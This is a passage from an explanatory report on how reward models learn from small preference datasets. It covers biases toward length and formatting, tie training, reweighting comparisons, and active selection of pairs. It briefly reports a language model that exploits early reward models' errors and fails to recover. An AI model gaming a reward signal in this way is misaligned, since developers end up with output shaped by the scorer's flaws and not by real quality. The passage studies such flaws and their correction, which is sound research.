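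Early mistakes lasted longer in the language model that wrote the answers. When Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original language model in each round, results improved steadily. When they continued from the previous round's model, it couldn't recover from exploiting the early reward models' errors, even though the later reward models were better. They attribute this partly to its answers becoming less varied. Starting halfway between the old and new weights helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

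### When early scores shape later comparisons

An early reward model can influence its successors even if developers discard its weights. They use it to train the language model that writes the next answers, or to pick which answers go into the next pairs, so its mistakes can affect the data its successors are trained on.

In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a reward model ranks several answers to each prompt, and the best and worst become a new preference pair for DPO, with no judge checking the label. The team noticed a significant length bias in its early runs of this kind. Choosing pairs this way could greatly amplify a slight preference for length in the original labels. In Singhal and colleagues' study, the WebGPT labels favored the longer answer 55.7% of the time, and the resulting reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, that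 correlation implies that the highest-scoring of eight answers will be longer than the lowest-scoring one about 96% of the time.

An independent judge breaks this loop but may not reverse the error. If the language model has learned to pad all its answers, the two answers in a new pair will be about equally long, so a judge who dislikes padding can't show it by choosing between them. In the linear model, reducing the typical difference in length to a tenth reduces λ to a hundredth. Correcting half of an error in the length weight then takes about 2,770 steps instead of 27. Keeping some answers from the original language model in every round would preserve the contrast in length. Choosing pairs that the current reward model is likely to get wrong might also preserve it, though that has its own risks.

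This route to persistence seems more plausible for a small first batch than lasting damage to the reward model's weights, because it doesn't require the network to resist later evidence, which may never be collected. But it matters only if developers use the early model to generate or select data, and few would do that after a hundred comparisons.

### How much room is left for the first hundred pairs

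Repeating ordinary reward-model training with a new random seed is a weak test of path dependence, because the seed changes which comparisons come first. Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model with five seeds on the same data, reshuffled each time. Overall scores on RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. That spread includes the effects of the initial head and the order of the entire dataset, so a typical change in the first hundred comparisons probably accounts for even less.

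On one part of the benchmark, however, the spread was 0.072, which Melikidze and colleagues interpret as sensitivity in judging subtle differences. The BERT experiments also show that models with similar overall accuracy can follow different rules. So even when the benchmark score is stable across seeds, the resulting models may differ in how much they reward length or formatting.

There is fairly strong evidence, mainly from the curriculum experiments, that order can affect a reward model, but only weak evidence that the first hundred comparisons of a long, shuffled run leave a permanent preference. The experiments that found lasting early damage used either many passes over the early data or a much longer bad start, and the order effects in pretrained models are at least as easy to explain by the data that came last. Five seeds are too few to settle the question, and random shuffles rarely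 produce a badly misleading start. Developers who already train with several seeds could learn more with almost no extra work by testing each finished model on pairs that differ only in length, and checking whether its preference follows the mean difference in length among its first hundred comparisons.

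## Experiments that change which comparisons are used

The choice of comparisons in a dataset seems to matter more than their order. In several experiments, researchers add, relabel or reweight a small share of the pairs, retrain the model and measure what changes. These are causal tests because, if the rest of the training stays the same, a new preference must come from the altered pairs.

### How few pairs can create a bias

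In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to prefer lists and bold text. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, and deleted every pair that contained the format they were studying. Then they mixed in a few new pairs. Each contained the same answer with and without the format, and the label always favored the formatted version. They trained the reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one pass over the data and tested it on 200 pairs built like the new ones.

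| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Approximate number | Answer with a list wins | Answer with bold text wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% | not tested |

So about a hundred pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists. The number may be smaller, because the counts in the table assume that the percentages refer to all 71,600 pairs. Lists are common in UltraFeedback, so deleting the pairs that contain them could have removed half the dataset, and 0.14% of the rest would be about 50 pairs. The first increase for bold text is within the sampling error of a 200-pair test, but the increase at 0.70% is not.

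The test measures how often an answer wins, not by how much, so even a slight bonus for lists could produce these results. But the preference was large enough to have a practical effect. When Zhang and colleagues used some of their more heavily biased reward models to choose training data for a language model, its answers contained more lists and bold text.

This experiment shows how much influence a hundred pairs can have if they all agree and nothing else in the data contradicts them. It doesn't test early training, because these pairs were scattered through the run, at roughly one for every five or six updates. Zhang and colleagues had deleted all the pairs that could have contradicted them, so lists here are comparable to the rare features in the earlier linear model, whose weights recovered slowly from early errors, rather than to length.

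### Pairs from only two language models

A cheap way to get a first hundred comparisons is to have a large language model and a small one answer the same prompts, and label the large model's answer as preferred. This needs no judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what goes wrong. If the large model uses some stylistic feature in a share p₁ of its answers and the small model in a share p₂, a classifier that sees only this feature can predict the label with accuracy

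½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

For example, if the large model writes bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. The gap between the two shares, 0.50, is also the mean feature difference, so a reward model learns to reward bullet points from its first update. The number of comparisons doesn't appear in the formula. This data bias comes entirely from the choice of generators and doesn't require a judge who likes bullet points.

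If the large model uses more headings than the small one in math answers and fewer in code, the two gaps may cancel out in an average over the whole dataset. A reward model that can tell math from code can still use headings to predict the label in both.

Curci and colleagues tested this with DPO on six small language models. All six improved on average when trained on a dataset with answers from many generators. When they replaced those answers with pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three of the models got worse and the others gained little or nothing. The original dataset also used an AI judge, so the replacement removed both the judge and the variety of generators. But adding more generators without a judge recovered part of the loss for most models, which suggests that the lack of variety caused at least part of it.

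Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and its score on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.100 from a base of 0.290. Pairs drawn at random from 30 language models, with an AI judge choosing the winner, raised it by 0.278. Yet the Qwen pairs gave the best average results of any method when the team used them for DPO, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Curci and colleagues. Much of that advantage came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Learning a model's style is also more useful in DPO than in reward modeling. A language model that learns to write more like Qwen3-32B has probably improved, even if it has only copied the style, but a reward model that has learned to recognize that style is of little use for comparing answers by other models.

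### Training on ties

The previous two experiments show how to create a bias. Tie training, which Moya and colleagues proposed along with their theorem about spurious weights, is a way to remove one. It has three steps:

1. Make pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, such as a short and a long version of the same correct solution.
2. Choose the "preferred" answer in each pair by a coin toss.
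3. Add these pairs to the ordinary comparisons and train as usual, with no change to the loss.

Adding random labels sounds like adding noise, but it has a systematic effect. Suppose that the model's margin in favor of the long answer in a tie is m. If the coin picks the long answer, the pair pushes the weight on length up with strength 1 − σ(m). If it picks the short one, the pair pushes the weight down with strength σ(m). The average push is

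½ (1 − σ(m)) − ½ σ(m) = ½ − σ(m) = −½ tanh(m/2),

multiplied by the difference in length. In the 100-pair example, the model ended with a weight of 0.47 on length, so a tie pushes this weight up with strength 0.385 or down with strength 0.615. On average it goes down. The push gets weaker as the weight shrinks and disappears at zero, so ties alone can't make the model dislike long answers.

The two answers are equally correct, so the difference in correctness is zero, and so is the push on its weight, whatever the label. (The weight on correctness can still change indirectly, because the ordinary comparisons have to be fitted again once the weight on length has moved.)

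Adding 100 ties to the 100-pair example would halve the linearized weight on length, from 0.4 to 0.2, and leave the weight on correctness at 1.6. If the length difference in each tie were twice the usual amount, 25 ties would have the same effect, because a tie's contribution grows with the square of the difference while margins are small.

With so few pairs, labelling ties by coin toss can favor one length by chance. Among 100 ties, the longer answer might easily win 55 tosses, which would add half as much evidence for length as the original comparisons contained. Entering every tie twice, once with each answer marked as preferred, avoids this.

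Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model that recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO training, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose correctly 92% of the time on data similar to the training data, but only 64% of the time when the researchers reversed the irrelevant correlations. Tie training raised accuracy under reversed correlations to 87% without changing accuracy on the similar data. Their small neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations had been stuck at about 25%, and it rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training data.

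The benefit of ties was hard to see when the network had little training data. This is expected because ties are a remedy for data bias, and a model trained on only a hundred comparisons is also affected by sampling accidents in thousands of other features.

### How to find a true tie

The main objection to the method is that it requires knowing which answers are equally good. Asking the judges doesn't solve this if the judges are biased. When a judge who slightly overrates long answers calls two answers equal, the longer one is probably worse by just enough to cancel the bias. A reward model that has copied the judge's bias will also score the two answers equally, so training on the tie won't correct it. Such ties can remove a spurious weight that comes from a correlation in the data, but not one that comes from the judge's own bias. Moya and colleagues exclude this case from their theory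 by assuming that preferences don't depend on spurious features.

Editing an answer is safer than asking a judge. If developers know which feature is spurious, they can change it directly, as in the hotel experiment. If they only suspect a few, such as length, tone and formatting, they can have a language model rewrite answers to vary each one without changing the content. The rewrites don't have to be perfect, because near-ties work too. Moya and colleagues also suggest combining answers across prompts when nobody knows what to look for, but they regard constructing ties automatically as an open problem. Developers also have to decide which features shouldn't count. Adding length ties trains the model to give no value to extra words, which is wrong for questions that deserve a full answer.

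*Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026) examines how few ties from a pool are enough. A tie does nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score, so the simplest rule is to train a model on the ordinary comparisons, score both answers in every tie, and keep the ties whose scores differ most. The researchers then retrain from the original starting point with the selected ties included. In a linear model, 100 ties chosen this way worked as well as about 300 chosen at random.

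| Task, with spurious correlations reversed | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a hotel | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Choosing the safe answer when the unsafe one usually has more emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. A more elaborate selection rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. It did no better than the simple rule on hotels and did worse on emojis.

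In all these tasks, the researchers controlled the spurious features and could make reliable ties. With real answers, some ties could be false. A rewriting model that shortens a hundred solutions might delete a crucial step from five of them. A good reward model would give these five false ties unusually large margins, so the rule would select them first and teach the reward model that the missing step doesn't matter. Someone should check the ties with the largest margins by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred.

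### Reweighting existing comparisons

Patterning, which Wang and colleagues applied to reward models in September 2026, gives each existing pair a new weight in the loss without adding new pairs. The team trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork comparisons. They then sampled many slightly different versions of its parameters and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the losses on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If a training pair's loss tends to be low when the Hard loss is low, giving that pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss.

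They used these measurements to calculate the smallest set of changes that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, so they swapped the labels on those pairs. Then they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, before | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| All subjects, after | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
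| Chat, before | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Chat, after | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Code, before | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Code, after | 73.2% | 52.9% | 29.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, because on average the gains on Hard pairs were offset by losses on Easy ones. In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard closed, while accuracy on Normal pairs, where style is equal, stayed about the same. The model could already recognize many correct chat answers, but its preference for style had been overriding this ability. In code, the model was close to guessing on Normal pairs, and reweighting the same comparisons didn't help.

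The team used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the improvement on RM-Bench comes partly from tuning to that benchmark. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The method also took a lot of computation, with about 2,000 hours on an Nvidia B200 chip for the measurements alone. The weights worked almost as well or better for a smaller and a larger Gemma 2 model, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points respectively, but they raised it by only 2.8 points for a Llama model. This further suggests that the effect of a comparison depends on the base model.

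Patterning also reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on RM-Bench's Easy pairs with harmless requests, which a model should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had lowered the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. Judged by length alone, they looked like any other pairs in which the longer answer won, but they also taught the model not to refuse harmless requests.

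To test this explanation, the team reset the weights of those 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained again. The drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the improvement on Hard pairs remained. So less than 3% of the comparisons accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. A version of patterning with separate targets for each subject avoided nearly all of the drop, but it gained less on Hard pairs and lost more on RewardBench 2.

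Simpler corrections for length, such as balancing the data, run the same risk because they also treat a pair only as evidence about length. This could be serious in a sample of a hundred comparisons. If only three pairs involve refusing a harmless request, dropping them to balance length removes all the sample's evidence about such refusals.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers trained it further on data meant to remove several biases. In pairs that differed only in formatting, its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5% and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, although the new data hadn't targeted either format.

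A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose judges like thorough answers, the model can't detect thoroughness directly, and length and lists are both signs of it. Each has a mean feature difference of 0.20 and an average squared difference of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. In the linearized equations, each gets a weight of 0.25. If developers force the weight on length to zero, the weight on lists rises to 0.40, because it now accounts for some of the preference that the weight on length accounted for before. Adding any number of ties that differ only in length would have the same result. Ties that also differ in lists, independently of length, would shrink both weights.

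*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a related experiment that changed the reward but not the comparisons. A penalty on length made a language model more confident and less accurate. The paper also reviews 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning, and finds that none were published with enough evidence to show that the method had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature or overcorrected. It recommends using the corrected reward model to select answers from, or train, at least two different language models, and checking whether length, confidence and sycophancy have changed.

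### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

All of these methods repair an existing dataset. Someone who hasn't bought the first hundred labels yet can choose which pairs to send to the judges. This is called active selection, and it usually means picking pairs the current model is uncertain about.

Researchers disagree about which pairs count as uncertain. Many methods choose the pair with the widest range of plausible margins. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels, because a margin somewhere between 1 and 5 has a wide range but the winner is already known. They would instead label a pair whose margin lies between −0.3 and 0.7, since either side could still win. They prove that, when a linear model describes the judge, a method based on this idea needs close to the smallest possible number of labels to rank every pair in a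 pool correctly. They also report better results than earlier methods on real and simulated preferences.

With a hundred labels, ranking every pair correctly may be the wrong goal. When the true margin is 0.2, a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry rule picks the better answer only 55% of the time. Developers who learned about such a pair only by asking about it repeatedly would need roughly 270 labels to be 95% confident of the winner. Labels on other pairs also help, but labels on close pairs are still noisy.

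A more basic weakness is that uncertainty means little before the model has learned anything. If all the weights are zero, every margin is zero and every pair is equally uncertain. The expected information from a label then depends only on how the two answers differ in the model's representation, and is largest when they are far apart. Selection will therefore favor the pairs that Xie and colleagues found already dominate the early gradients. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) is devoted to this cold-start problem.

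The first labels can also lead to poor choices of later comparisons. In the modified example, where longer answers won 95 of 100 comparisons, suppose the model has learned to reward only length. It will score a long wrong answer well above a short correct one, so a rule that selects pairs with margins near zero will skip that pair, although it is the one most likely to expose the mistake. The rule will select answers of equal length instead. Some of those pairs will differ in correctness, so their labels can teach the model to reward it. As the weight on correctness grows, the margins will shrink for pairs in which the longer answer is wrong, and the rule will start to select them. But a hundred labels may not be enough for this to happen.

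### Active selection against random choice

Active selection has had mixed results in experiments. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared five ways of measuring uncertainty in simulated control tasks, with labels computed from the true reward. Active selection was clearly better than random choice with three of them, about equal with one, and no help with the other.

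Random choice is harder to beat with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in DPO, with the model writing new answers during training. The method picked prompts on which the model's answers were unpredictable, then pairs of answers with a large difference in the reward implied by the model. It did not consistently improve win rates, and it took about 20 times as long per round as random choice. It did help a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on randomly chosen pairs. Active selection prevented this loss. The study covered only one method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

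Melikidze and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the pairs of answers used to train a reward model. For each prompt, they used the predictions of a group of small networks to apply a rule and choose two answers from the 30 language models. An AI judge then labelled the pair. The team trained a separate reward model on all the chosen pairs.

| Rule for choosing the two answers | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
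|---|---|
| Both likely to be among the best | 0.224 |
| Random | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.297 |
| One likely to be very good, one likely to be very bad | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.339 |

The difference between choosing the most uncertain comparison and choosing at random was less than 0.02, which the team treats as noise. The two rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality did best, which goes against the advice to label close pairs. This may be because a judge makes fewer mistakes when one answer is much worse. Zhao and Jun also had a different aim, which was to get the close pairs right as well.

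These results come from tens of thousands of comparisons, by which time the model choosing the pairs has learned a good deal. The advantage in the first batch is probably much smaller. A very good answer and a very bad one also usually differ in many ways at once, including length, so the reward model can learn little from the pair about which difference mattered. A benchmark average might not reveal this problem.

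### How to spend a hundred labels

A designer who wants to know whether judges reward length or correctness can do better than any of these rules. The features are known in advance, so the designer can make informative pairs instead of using a model to find them.

The best subject is one with verifiable answers, such as school math. For each of 100 problems, one language model writes a correct and an incorrect solution, each in a short and a long version. Using the same model for both sides keeps the label from depending on which model wrote a solution, and using a new problem each time avoids the correlated pairs that rankings produce. The designer then sends one pair per problem to a judge. The last column of the table assumes the judge has the weights from the exact fit in the 100-pair example, 2.3 for correctness and 0.47 for length.

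| Pair | Labels | What the margin measures | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer, short wrong one | 25 | Correctness plus length | Correct answer wins 94% |
| Short correct answer, long wrong one | 25 | Correctness minus length | Correct answer wins 86% |
| Long and short answers, equally correct | 50 | Length alone | Longer answer wins 62% |

The second row is the most important. A judge who ignored correctness and preferred longer answers 62% of the time would pick the correct answer in about 10 of these 25 pairs, and the judge in the example would pick it in 21 or 22, so 25 labels are enough to tell the two judges apart. In the original sample, only 10 of the 100 pairs compared a short correct answer with a long wrong one.

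The design also changes what a reward model would learn first. In the original sample, the first update gave more weight to length than to correctness. With this design, the expected mean feature differences are 0.16 for length and 0.40 for correctness, so correctness gets more weight. The two answers in each pair are edited versions of similar text, so they also differ in fewer irrelevant features. If editing held nine-tenths of those features constant, then by the earlier calculation for a head with 4,096 features, a short correct answer would have a 55% chance of beating a long wrong one after a single step, compared with slightly below 50% in the original sample.

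That is still a poor reward model. The design also can't reliably detect a mild preference for length. If the longer of two equally correct answers is preferred 60% of the time, the designer needs about 200 such pairs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and this plan has 50. The labels are also about math solutions that a language model wrote to order. What a reward model learns from them might not apply to ordinary answers, just as the balanced RLCD data didn't remove the link with length that Singhal and colleagues measured elsewhere.

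If the designer has already decided that length shouldn't count, the 50 pairs in the last row don't need a judge. The designer can enter each pair in the training data as a tie, once with each label, and spend the money saved on 50 more labels for pairs in which the short answer is correct. But then the designer can no longer find out from the experiment whether the judges had a good reason for preferring the longer answers.
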